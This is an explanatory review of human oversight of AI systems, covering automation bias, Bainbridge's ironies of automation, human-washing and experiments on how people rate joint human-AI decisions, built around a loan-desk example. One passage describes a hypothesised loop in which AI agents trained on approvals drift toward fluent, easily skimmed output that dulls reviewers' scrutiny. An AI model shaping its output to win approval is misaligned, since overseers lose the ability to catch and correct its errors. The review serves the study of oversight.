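# Perceived objectivity and automation bias when people oversee AI systems

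## What a human check on an AI system is meant to do

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it, typically with the authority to change how it runs or what its output leads to. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses roughly that definition, and the European Union's AI Act requires such supervision for high-risk systems. The arrangement rests on the assumption that someone who sees a machine's recommendation will weigh it and notice when it is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have doubted that assumption for more than forty years.

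Suppose a bank uses a learning system to assess loan applications. This is a program that has learned from past loans how to score applicants, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it. It also flags files that look odd, such as one in which the stated income and the bank statements disagree. A loan officer sees the recommendation and the file, then accepts or changes the recommendation. Under the bank's written lending rule, monthly repayments may not exceed 35 per cent of an applicant's verified income, and a short credit history is not in itself a reason to refuse.

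The bank is the operator, the organisation whose purposes the system should serve. The officer is the reviewer, who checks the machine's output and can change it. The resulting decision is a joint judgement, one that a person and a machine reach together. The reviewer's job is to make sure those decisions follow the lending rule, which neither the officer's own preferences about borrowers nor the machine's score can replace.

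*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a cycle in which the reviewer monitors the task, assesses the risks against the goals of oversight, and decides whether to intervene. The reviewer may override an output, halt the system or do nothing. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake can also report it to people who can fix the system, since overriding individual outputs doesn't fix the cause.

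### Where the person stands

A person can oversee the lending system in one of three ways. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when no loan goes out until the officer approves it. The officer is "on the loop" when the system's decisions take effect on their own while the officer watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Someone at head office is "over the loop" when they set the targets and read the monthly totals of refusals by branch and of defaults.

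*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how each of these forms of oversight tends to fail. Approving every case gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and reviewers with heavy caseloads start to rubber-stamp. Monitoring keeps the system fast, but the people doing it become less vigilant over time. Reviewing totals works at any volume but finds harm to individuals late. The book therefore favours matching oversight to the stakes, with individual approval for loans above a set value and lighter supervision for the rest. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants described approving each decision as the current default, and many expected a move towards monitoring as confidence grows.

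Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approving and monitoring differ in kind. They compare a loan officer who approves decisions to a gate, because no decision is issued without the officer, and one who monitors them to a switch, because the officer can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. An officer is "in the loop" if the system waits for a click and "on the loop" if a decision goes through unless the officer vetoes it within sixty seconds, though the two screens may look almost identical. Baum and Laux treat the periodic review of past decisions as a delayed form of monitoring. It affects future loans, through changed settings or retraining, but not those already decided. If the bank holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed them, the reviewer can still stop any of them, so the length of the delay matters less than whether the check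 comes before the decision takes effect.

The term "human in the loop" is not used consistently. Guidelines published in 2019 by a European Union expert group define it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In Baum and Laux's terms, merely being able to intervene would put the officer on the loop. When a lender is said to keep a human in the loop, it helps to ask what happens to an application if the human does nothing.

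Pressing a compulsory "approve" button on every file is not oversight either if the officer never really judges the files. Baum and Laux count such an officer as a working part of the process. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared for the job and can consciously monitor and intervene, so that the risks fall substantially. One officer may hold both roles, but Baum and Laux regard this as a hazard to design around, because a person whose action keeps the process running can lose the critical distance that oversight needs.

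### The claim and its three links

The worry about desks of this kind is a chain of three claims.

Link 1: People credit the joint judgement of officer and machine with more objectivity than they would credit to the officer alone.

Link 2: Because of that credit, they check it less.

Link 3: Because they check it less, drift passes unnoticed, drift being a gradual departure of the actual decisions from what the operator intended.

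Suppose the lending rule does not allow officers to refuse applicants for having a short credit history, but over a year the system recommends refusing more and more of them on that ground. The officers regard the score as neutral and confirm it. Their managers see that a person and a seemingly impartial machine agree, so they skip the audit they would have ordered for an officer working alone, and nobody checks the refusals against the rule.

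Each link needs its own test. For the first, researchers can show people the same decision under different labels and compare the ratings. For the second, they need to measure whether people who think the judgement is more objective open fewer documents or correct fewer wrong outputs. For the third, someone has to know that the decisions have shifted, and then find out whether fuller checking would have revealed the shift.

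Human checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to perceived objectivity. An officer may stop checking because of fatigue, or because the bank counts files per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an invented example in which a human reviews some three hundred loan-servicing proposals a day, which leaves one person working eight hours about 96 seconds for each. Teaching that reviewer that machines make mistakes would do little to help. Drift can also get past an officer who reads every file carefully, since each refusal may look defensible by itself and the shift shows only in the totals.

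Evidence for the first link is easy to overstate. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people may prefer algorithmic to human judgement in analytical and predictive tasks, where they see machines as more objective or consistent, and that they accept AI less readily in healthcare, criminal justice and moral evaluation. Lending doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a loan decision both predicts repayment and judges a person. More importantly, these comparisons are between a machine and a human, so they don't show how people view a joint judgement. People might credit it with both the machine's neutrality and the loan officer's good sense, or they might suspect it of combining the faults of both.

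### Objectivity, accuracy and reasonable trust

Perceived objectivity is the degree to which people believe a judgement is free of personal bias, interest or emotion, whether or not it is. In a narrow sense, this belief is correct about a loan-scoring system, which has no relatives among the applicants and no moods. Accuracy is a separate matter, and in lending it can be measured by whether borrowers repay or by whether decisions follow the rule. Refusing everyone with a short credit history might well improve repayment while violating the rule. Impartiality, a third concept, requires that applicants who are alike in every respect relevant under the rule receive the same answer.

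*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a loan-servicing example of a system that looks neutral but fails this last requirement. The system has no field for gender but infers it from names. In a simulated log, accounts that the system took to be women's drew adverse action 6.0 percentage points more often on average, at equal risk. The disparity was planted to show that an audit could recover it, so the figure doesn't describe a real lender. The mechanism is still plausible, and the missing gender field would reassure people who hadn't run the audit.

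Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an officer confirms a refusal even though the payslips in the file contradict the income figure the machine used. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an officer sees no flag on a forged payslip and so never checks it. Complacency is monitoring a machine less than its reliability warrants. It overlaps with automation bias, and some researchers would merge the two. For a supervisor, the main difference is that complacency shows in how rarely an officer opens the file, while automation bias shows in what the officer decides when the file contradicts the machine's output.

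Both differ from sensible reliance on a good tool, and the difference turns on how much checking the machine's reliability warrants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a formula for the expected cost of each decision:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of decisions that go out unreviewed, c the cost of reviewing one, h the expected harm from one unreviewed decision, and β a measure of how far errors spread into later decisions. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they spread, reviewing only some decisions can be cheapest. For example, if h is 0.8c and β is 1.5, the bank should let only about 8 per cent go out unreviewed. The book presents this as a conceptual model, and nobody has estimated its parameters.

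The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error, so that a reviewed decision carries no harm. Suppose instead that the officer corrects only a share q of the wrong outputs, called the catch rate. Review then pays only if q times h exceeds c, assuming that errors do not spread and ignoring correct outputs that the officer spoils. Say errors cost the bank an average of 12 euros per unreviewed recommendation, and a review costs 5 euros. A perfect reviewer is worth having, but one who catches a third of the errors saves only 4 euros per review, which is less than the review costs.

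An officer who agrees with the machine in 98 cases out of 100 may be complacent or may be reasonable. No one can tell which from the agreement rate without also knowing how often the machine was wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument that people are poor monitors of machines. It discusses process plants and flight decks, where a control system does the work and a person, whom Bainbridge calls the operator, stands by in case something goes wrong. The equivalent person at the lending desk is the reviewer. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it isn't.

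Drawing on vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Compulsory logs are a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the rate of machine failures to keep people alert, since they would then stop trusting the system. Anyone who wants to hide planted errors (cases with a known wrong output) among real cases has to address that objection.

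Taking over from an automated system can go wrong because skills fade without use. People learn a process only by working with it and seeing the results, and they need time to get a feel for its current state. Workers at manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Someone who has been monitoring has had little of this practice, but has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job demands more skill than average. The first people to monitor automated plants had been manual workers and were, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

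Another part of the argument applies more directly to lending. The plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the worker, faster and taking more factors into account. The worker cannot verify in real time that the computer follows its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to accept or reject them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The bank can partly avoid this problem because its officer can compare a recommendation with a written rule and the documents in the file, without having to predict better than the machine who will repay. This comparison is less useful when the rule is vague.

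Not all of this applies outside the control room. The half-hour limit concerns people watching a quiet display, so it fits an officer who monitors the system much better than one who approves each loan and faces a steady run of files. The loss of practice seems to apply to both. Baum and Laux's test of how far that loss has gone is whether the person could have reached the same judgement independently. In their example, a clinician who has long supervised an early-warning system in intensive care comes to perceive risk as the system represents it, even when overriding it. An officer who learned lending while using the system might perceive risk this way from the start.

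### When the machine learns

Bainbridge was writing about control systems whose designers had specified the correct behaviour, or could have. Even in those systems, automatic control could hide a fault by compensating for each change until it could no longer control the trend. A learning system is harder to check because its behaviour comes from data and changes when the bank or its supplier updates it. The new version may weigh applicants differently although nobody decided that it should. In some systems, the update uses the reviewers' past decisions as examples of the right answer. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes oversight as working in both directions because people's choices and patterns of use influence how AI systems learn and adapt.

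Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how human oversight could fail for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. A tired reviewer may quickly approve a doubtful plan because its rationale reads fluently, when an alert reviewer might have withheld approval. If training counts approvals as successes, the system can shift towards output that gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Such output then makes scrutiny less likely the next time. The position paper presents this as a potential loop and does not measure it in a working system.

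The loop would arise at the lending desk if officers confirmed recommendations without examining them and the supplier retrained the system on the confirmed files. The mistaken refusal of an applicant with a short credit history would then become evidence for refusing similar applicants. Officers would agree with the system more often from one version to the next, and a manager who tracked only the agreement rate would think the desk was improving. The manager would have to check a set of refusals against the lending rule to discover the mistakes.

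## Testing whether people find the joint judgement more objective

To test Link 1, a researcher writes three accounts of the same loan refusal that differ only in who decided: the officer alone, the scoring system alone, or the officer after seeing the system's recommendation. Each participant reads one account, chosen at random, and rates the decision. With enough participants, a clear difference between the average ratings must come from who was said to have decided, because the groups do not differ systematically in anything else.

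Of the three comparisons that the three accounts allow, Link 1 depends only on the one between the joint judgement and the officer alone. A higher rating for the joint judgement than for the machine alone would suggest only that people like having a human involved. They might still rate the officer alone highest.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment about a municipality's search for illegal holiday rentals. Some of the 223 participants read that an AI system assessed a reported property and that its output triggered a warning letter. Others read that a civil servant weighed the system's output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the second arrangement as much more able, and the difference between the two arrangements accounted for about a third of the variation in perceived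 ability. They also rated it as more benevolent, although its average was still on the uncaring side, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. Nobody read about a civil servant working without the system, so the experiment doesn't test Link 1, which is about the effect of adding a machine to a human's judgement.

It also matters whether each participant sees one account or several. Yurrita and colleagues describe an experiment by Nagtegaal (2021) on how fair public employees find different procedures. For complex tasks, the employees preferred a person with an algorithm to a person alone when they saw the two options side by side, but not when separate groups each saw one option. A loan applicant normally meets only one procedure, so using separate groups comes closer to the applicant's position. Showing the options side by side is closer to the position of a manager choosing between two ways of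 running the desk.

### Readers and news bylines

Link 1 has its most direct support in journalism, where readers often accuse reporters of bias and some outlets use software to write routine stories. In an experiment published in 2019 and summarised by NewsLab, Franklin Waddell of the University of Florida had 612 participants read a news article whose byline named a journalist, an automated system or both. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *AI Research Shows Automated Journalism More Trusted When Paired With Human Touch* reports that readers saw the joint version as the least biased and the most credible. Waddell's explanation is that people associate algorithms with less bias and still get the human touch they expect from a reporter. This is very close to Link 1, and Waddell asked about bias directly instead of inferring it from general approval.

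The result has not held up well in similar experiments. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source*, showed 511 Americans fifteen headlines about Donald Trump, some slanted for him, some against him and some neutral. The byline named a staff reporter, "an automated journalism algorithm" or both. On a seven-point credibility scale, the reporter alone averaged 4.19, the reporter and algorithm together 4.07, and the algorithm alone 3.75.

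Jia and Liu conclude that people find a human author more credible than an algorithm or a combination of the two. The evidence for the second comparison is weak. The test they report compares all three groups at once, so it doesn't show which pairs differ, and the gap between the reporter and the combined author is only 0.12 points. With about 170 people in each group and a typical spread of about 1.25 points, chance alone often produces a gap of that size. It is safer to conclude that people found the algorithm less credible when it worked alone, and the joint byline no more credible than the reporter's.

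Participants also rated how far each headline leaned for or against Trump, from −5 to +5, and the byline had no significant overall effect on these ratings. Trump's supporters gave the neutral headlines an average of −0.10 under the reporter's name and −0.55 under the joint byline, so they saw slightly more hostility in the joint version. This difference is in the opposite direction to Waddell's finding, but the two groups had only 55 and 40 members, which is too few to support a conclusion.

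Jia and Liu suggest that the results may conflict because Waddell's articles also carried the name of a news outlet, Fox News or MSNBC, and readers' opinions of the outlet could have affected their ratings. Jia and Liu add that the difference in message credibility between Waddell's three bylines was only marginally significant, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*Man vs. Machine* (Tandoc, Lim and Wu, 2020) compared the same three kinds of author with 420 participants from Singapore and found no overall difference in how credible people thought the author or the article. The study also varied whether the article was objective. This did not affect the human author's credibility, but the algorithm was rated less credible when the article was not objective, perhaps because readers had expected it to be neutral. Participants rated the joint author as more credible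 when the article was not objective than when it was. The reason is unclear, but the result fits poorly with the idea that a joint byline makes the reporter seem neutral by association with the machine. If it did, one would expect the joint author to lose credibility as the algorithm did.

### Public decisions

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) specified how work was divided between humans and machines, and varied that division in four steps. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about three public decisions with the same division of labour: where to expect violent crime, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Participants did not learn how any case turned out, so they rated the procedure, not its result. They answered both questions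 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who did what | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official analysed the case in depth and decided | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A computer analysed the case, and the official always did a separate analysis before deciding | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| The decision usually rested on the computer's analysis, and the official did a separate one only in some cases | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The computer decided, and no official could override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

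The second row is the best evidence outside journalism that people rate a joint judgement above one made by a person alone. The advantage of 0.31 points is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the typical spread between participants. It also depends on how much of the work the official does. When the official usually relied on the computer, fairness ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those for the official alone.

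Part of this fairness advantage comes from perceived accuracy. Participants thought that the official and computer together would estimate the facts more accurately, and when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for this belief, the advantage shrank and became only marginally significant. People may value the pair for getting more cases right rather than for being more impartial.

Each case in the second row also receives two analyses, compared with one in the first. Participants may have welcomed the second look itself, and might have been just as pleased if the official had consulted a colleague. Testing this would require another group that reads about an official advised by a second official. Higher ratings for the official advised by a computer would then be much better evidence that people see the computer as especially neutral.

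In political decisions people also care about having a say. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, therefore asked about three aspects of legitimacy. Input legitimacy is whether citizens could take part in the decision and influence it. Throughput legitimacy is how fair, satisfactory and appropriate participants found the process. Output legitimacy is whether the decision would reach its goals and whether participants accepted it. The 1,205 German participants read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version an AI system proposed sites and the regional authority approved them. In the other a citizens' council made the first selection before the authority approved it.

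On a five-point scale, the version with AI scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy. The estimated difference in ratings of the process was about 0.01 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes differences much larger than 0.1 points in either direction. Output legitimacy did not differ detectably either. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the input rating may have been lower because only the version without AI had a citizens' council, which few real planning procedures have. People may therefore have been reacting to the lack of a council rather than to the AI.

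An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers had no citizens' council. In it, 572 members of a German online panel read that politicians alone decided the European Union's annual budget, that an AI system alone decided it, or that politicians passed a budget the system had suggested. The joint arrangement again scored about a quarter of a point below politicians alone on input legitimacy, which concerns whose voice counts, but it matched them on the process, the budget's goals and acceptance of the decision. So the council is probably not the whole explanation, and at least in politics, taking advice from an AI system seems to slightly lower how people rate decision-makers on input legitimacy.

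Lünich and colleagues also found that participants who trusted AI in general rated the process and the decision more favourably, and that this relationship was stronger when the procedure involved AI. Average ratings can therefore be equal across procedures even if AI involvement raises some people's opinion of a decision and lowers others'.

### Judges and the risk of human-washing

The stakes are higher in court, where a judge can take away a person's freedom. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to rate the fairness of a legal decision and varied what they learned about its source. Participants rated an AI judge as less fair than a human judge, both in its procedure and in how it treated people. They rated a human and AI judging together about as fair as a human alone.

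An experiment of this size cannot establish that the two are equal. If the three groups were about the same size, each had about 88 people, which is usually enough to detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found an advantage half that size, which could easily have gone undetected here.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) had far more participants, with 7,651 across two experiments. They evaluated decisions on criminal sentences, on bail (whether an accused person may stay free until trial) and in arbitration (where a neutral third party settles a dispute outside court). The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision.

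*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (University of Hong Kong, 2026) also varied how carefully the judge reviewed the case. Some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, both where the judge worked alone and where the judge had an algorithm's help. In a fifth version, the algorithm decided alone. Because each kind of review appears both with and without the algorithm, the design avoids the common mistake of comparing a hurried judge who has an algorithm with a careful judge who doesn't. If the hurried judge looked worse in that comparison, either the haste or the algorithm could be the reason.

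Participants found the algorithm alone less fair than a human judge, which the team calls the human–AI fairness gap. Putting a human in charge of the final decision closed the gap, even when the human's review was minimal. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) had already announced this result from an analysis of more than 4,800 observations, before the later data came in. Link 1 would require participants to find the joint judgement fairer than the human judge's, but they found it only equally fair.

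Hermstrüwer and Langenbach both belong to this team, and participants in their 2023 experiment did care how much work the official did. The two results partly agree. In both experiments, a joint judgement with little human involvement scored about the same as a human alone, but more involvement raised the score further only in 2023. The wording may explain some of this difference. In the 2023 version with low involvement, the official usually made no separate analysis, whereas the 2026 judge at least reviewed the case briefly. People may care more about whether a human looked at the case than about how long the human spent on it. The settings also differ, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

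Chen and colleagues report that the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partially among Black liberals. In the joint versions, Black participants rated the procedure as less fair than White participants did. This may be because a human judge reassures people only as far as they expect human judges to treat them fairly. Whatever the reason, a lender or court that looks only at average ratings could overlook a group whom the human reviewer does not reassure, and in lending that group may be the one a biased score would harm most.

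A token review earned as much approval as a real one, which worries Chen and colleagues. They call the danger human-washing, where an institution presents a nominal human check as real oversight and the human's presence makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose the bank writes in every refusal letter that a loan officer has reviewed the application, but on a busy day the officer spends twenty seconds on each file and confirms what the screen shows. If applicants respond to the sentence in the letter and not to the quality of the review, the bank gets as much approval for a twenty-second review as for a twenty-minute one. A manager under pressure to cut costs then has little reason to pay for the longer review, so human-washing can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

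Telling people how short the review is may not solve the problem. Participants in the brief versions read that the review was brief and still rated the joint procedure as highly as human judging. If a bank disclosed the average review time in its letters, fewer people might protest than one would hope.

This conclusion calls for caution, partly because each participant saw only one version, and a "brief review" is hard to evaluate without seeing a thorough one. Nagtegaal's public employees reacted differently once they could compare, and perhaps Chen and colleagues' participants would have too. Fairness ratings also don't measure behaviour. Someone who calls a procedure fair in a survey may still appeal when it goes against them, and may change their mind on learning that the reviewer missed an obvious error. The experiments show that token oversight can raise fairness ratings, but not how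 much it reduces complaints or audits.

Human-washing also means that the chain of claims doesn't need people to think more highly of the joint judgement than of a careful officer's own. If the officer barely looks, thinking equally highly of both is already a mistake. A manager who audits the joint desk as often as a desk of careful officers would be auditing it too little, even without believing that machines are especially objective.

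### Bias, credibility, fairness and legitimacy

These experiments measured different judgements, so their results are not interchangeable. Perceived bias is distinct from fairness, since a refused applicant may believe that the officer had no prejudice and still find the refusal unfair because nobody asked why they missed a payment. Credibility is also distinct from legitimacy. Another applicant may find the bank's reasons credible but deny that a bank should be allowed to use such a system at all.

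The results also differ by measure. In Jia and Liu's study, bylines changed credibility but had no significant overall effect on perceived bias. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought the computer alone was about as accurate as the official alone, but less fair. In the wind-turbine experiment, input legitimacy fell but the rating of the process did not change.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Joint judgement compared with a person alone |
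|---|---|---|---|
| Waddell, as summarised by NewsLab | 612 | Perceived bias, credibility | Less biased, more credible |
| Tandoc and colleagues | 420 | Credibility of author and article | No overall difference |
| Jia and Liu | 511 | Perceived bias, credibility | No significant effect on bias; credibility no higher |
| EU budget experiment | 572 | Legitimacy | Lower on citizens' influence, otherwise no detectable difference |
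| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | 1,598 | Fairness, accuracy | Fairer if the official always did a separate analysis, otherwise no detectable difference |
| Yurrita and colleagues | 223 | Ability, benevolence, integrity, fairness | Not tested |
| Lünich and colleagues | 1,205 | Legitimacy | Lower on citizens' influence, otherwise no detectable difference |
| Demir and colleagues | 264 | Fairness | Similar |
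| Chen and colleagues | 7,651 | Fairness | Equal even with minimal review, except among Black liberals |

There is little evidence that people find a joint judgement more objective than a person's alone. Perceived bias is the measure closest to perceived objectivity, and only Waddell found an advantage on it. Jia and Liu tested for an effect on bias and found none. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found an advantage in fairness, but it was small, required thorough human work and came partly from perceived accuracy.

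The evidence is much better for the weaker claim that people find a joint judgement about as acceptable as a person's. This holds for courts, budgets and wind turbines, and the two largest experiments that bear on it are also the most precise. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a similar result by Simmons (2018), in which 600 participants saw no difference in fairness between bail decisions made with and without a computer program. But Lünich and colleagues mention an experiment by Newman and colleagues (2020) whose participants rated a human alone above the combination.

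Equal fairness ratings do not refute Link 1, however. People may think that the machine makes the officer more neutral but the procedure colder. These two effects could cancel out in a single fairness rating, which would hide a rise in perceived objectivity. Lünich and colleagues consider this kind of ambivalence as one explanation for their own equal ratings. Settling the matter requires asking people about objectivity directly, but most of these researchers were interested in something else.

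The experiments also had the wrong participants for some purposes. They were readers, citizens and members of online panels who imagined a decision, whereas the people who check less in the chain are loan officers and the managers who order audits. These staff know the system, see its output every day and may have to answer for its mistakes. Their beliefs could be more favourable than the public's or much less so.

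### Running the test on one's own system

An operator can run such a test with a questionnaire and a set of old cases. The bank might proceed as follows.

1. Choose about six decided applications and remove anything that identifies the applicants. Include approvals and refusals, and at least one refusal that breaks the lending rule, such as a refusal for a short credit history alone.

2. Write five versions of how the bank decided: the officer alone after a thorough review, the officer alone after a brief one, the same two reviews with the system's recommendation, and the system alone. Describe the scrutiny in concrete terms. In the thorough version the officer compares the stated income with the payslips and checks the result against the lending rule, and in the brief version the officer reads a summary for twenty seconds. The brief version should match what really happens on a busy day.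 If people are scarce, drop the system alone first, because Link 1 does not need it. If there are people to spare, add an officer who consults a colleague.

3. Assign each participant to one version at random and keep the applications identical across versions. At the end, show everyone the brief and thorough joint reviews side by side and ask for a second rating. This reveals whether people who seemed indifferent to scrutiny simply had nothing to compare it with.

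4. Ask about objectivity before anything else. Three statements rated from 1 to 7 will do: personal bias did not affect this decision, nobody's own interests affected it, and emotion did not affect it. Then ask separately about accuracy, fairness and whether the participant would accept the decision. Finish by asking how large a part the officer and the system each played, as Lünich and colleagues did, to make sure that people noticed the difference between the versions.

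5. Recruit applicants, officers and the managers who order audits, and analyse them separately. To have a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, with a spread like the one Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed, the bank needs about 420 people per version. It may find that many applicants, but hardly that many managers. With 30 managers per version the test will reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points, so a null result from them says little.

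6. Compare the joint judgement with the officer alone at the same level of scrutiny, using the objectivity ratings. To claim that the two are equal, decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Then compare the brief joint review with the thorough one. If people rate them alike, the bank cannot treat their approval, or a lack of complaints, as evidence that its officers are really checking.

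## Checking whether the people affected still object

A refused applicant, like the loan officer, can catch a wrong recommendation. The applicant knows facts that are missing from the file and has more reason than anyone at the bank to look for a mistake. If the system starts refusing people for short credit histories, in violation of the lending rule, some of them may write in and ask why. Complaints and appeals are a second check on the system, and they can work even when the officers have stopped reading files.

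To object, an applicant has to suspect a mistake, expect someone to listen and know where to write. Many people give up at the last two steps. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people whose posts online platforms had removed. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had not, and some of those who had not appealed did not know how or expected no reply. Automating the decision can add to these obstacles. In the RAND report *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues point out that people may not know whom to blame for a program's decision, or may think it too opaque to challenge.

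Perceived objectivity matters most at the first step, because an applicant who assumes that the machine was neutral may never suspect a mistake.

### Bad news from a machine

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called this assumption the machine heuristic. People using this rule of thumb assume a result is neutral and exact because a machine produced it, without examining how the machine works. The rule is often right about arithmetic, but it is a poor guide to whether a system learned from biased decisions.

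In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) tested whether beliefs of this kind soften bad news. They ran six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, 177 students imagined being interns in a dispute over who deserved credit for a project. Either a human resources manager or an AI system decided for or against them, and they rated the decision-maker's fairness on a seven-point scale. Students who won rated the two about equally, but those who lost rated the AI system 0.72 points higher than the manager. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points and the system's by about half as much.

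The gap was 0.53 points when 421 American adults imagined losing a bonus. It also appeared when participants imagined losing their job after causing a car accident. Choi and Chao found it again when they repeated the car accident study with 638 people, mostly from Europe and Africa, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance.

Another experiment tested why. Students practised clicking on dots and were then told that either an AI or a research assistant had judged their practice unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds. They saw the AI as less emotional and therefore fairer, and those who thought the decision-maker fairer scored higher in the final round. Ratings of the decision-maker's objectivity did not help explain the scores. Freedom from emotion seems to have mattered more than the other parts of perceived objectivity as defined here.

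Participants in these experiments could not appeal. Most of the experiments asked them to rate how acceptable the decision was. The reported effect on acceptance works through perceived fairness, and people who saw the AI as fairer also found its decision more acceptable. In a later summary for managers, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" bad news from AI. The experiments did not test this prediction, though it is reasonable.

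The softening effect may also apply to some bank customers more than others. Choi and Chao's participants stood to lose something within an existing relationship, such as a bonus or a job, while a new loan applicant hopes to gain something. *Thumbs Up or Down*, which reports eleven studies of decisions such as those on applications, found that people reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, and that the difference was smaller for rejections. The bank might therefore see the effect when it cuts an existing customer's overdraft, but hardly at all when it refuses a new applicant.

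### Discrimination without a culprit

Appeals matter most when a system treats a whole group badly, which is also when the machine heuristic could do the most harm. In 2021 Bonezzi and Ostinelli reported that people, including members of stigmatised groups, think algorithms are more likely than humans to treat everyone equally. This belief made people less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes and more inclined to endorse the stereotypes behind them. If a branch refuses loans to many more women than men, people who trust the score may conclude that women are worse borrowers.

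In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had participants, including employees of Norwegian technology firms, read about hiring that discriminated by sex, age or race. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they were less likely to see a prejudiced motive. This matters, since outrage moves people to punish unfairness and organise against it. In the version published in 2022, participants were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

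These participants mostly judged what had happened to other people. A woman whom the bank has wrongly refused might complain even if she sees no malice, because she has a loan at stake. But journalists, consumer groups and her relatives may support her less if they think nobody meant any harm.

Telling people that algorithms can be biased might restore some suspicion. In Choi and Chao's last experiment, 1,092 people imagined being denied a bonus, and one of the three versions included a paragraph explaining that AI can learn managers' biases. This reminder probably weakened the AI's advantage over the manager without removing it. Choi and Chao conclude that it removed the advantage, but their analysis compares the reminded group with the average of all three groups, and the estimates for the reminded group are about halfway between those for the other two. A hiring experiment with 716 participants,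 *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), found that explaining how algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on people's views.

### When people judge the machine more harshly

Much other research finds the opposite of a machine heuristic. Algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is better than one's own judgement, became a research topic through experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). They found that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference* notes that both lines of research concern imperfect aids for forecasts and recommendations.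 Someone who receives such advice can ignore it, but a refused applicant cannot ignore the decision.

People may also prefer that a machine decide, and then like its decision less than a human's. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), over 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute income among them. They rated the two kinds of decision as equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's. So a bank could find in a survey that customers favour automated lending and still receive more complaints after introducing it.

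The RAND survey is the most direct evidence against the idea that people stop appealing. Treyger and colleagues showed 5,000 Americans two cases, an employer rejecting a well-qualified job applicant and an agency wrongly suspecting an unemployed person of fraud. Either humans or an AI algorithm had assessed each case. In the job case, 65 per cent called the algorithm's process unfair, against 23 per cent for the humans' process. In the fraud case, the figures were 70 and 42 per cent. Respondents were, if anything, slightly more willing to take legal action over the algorithm's decisions. A news report on the survey, *Sue an algorithm?*, gives figures with a small gap in the opposite direction for the job applicant, with 24.6 per cent willing to sue after an AI decision and 27.5 per cent after a human one.

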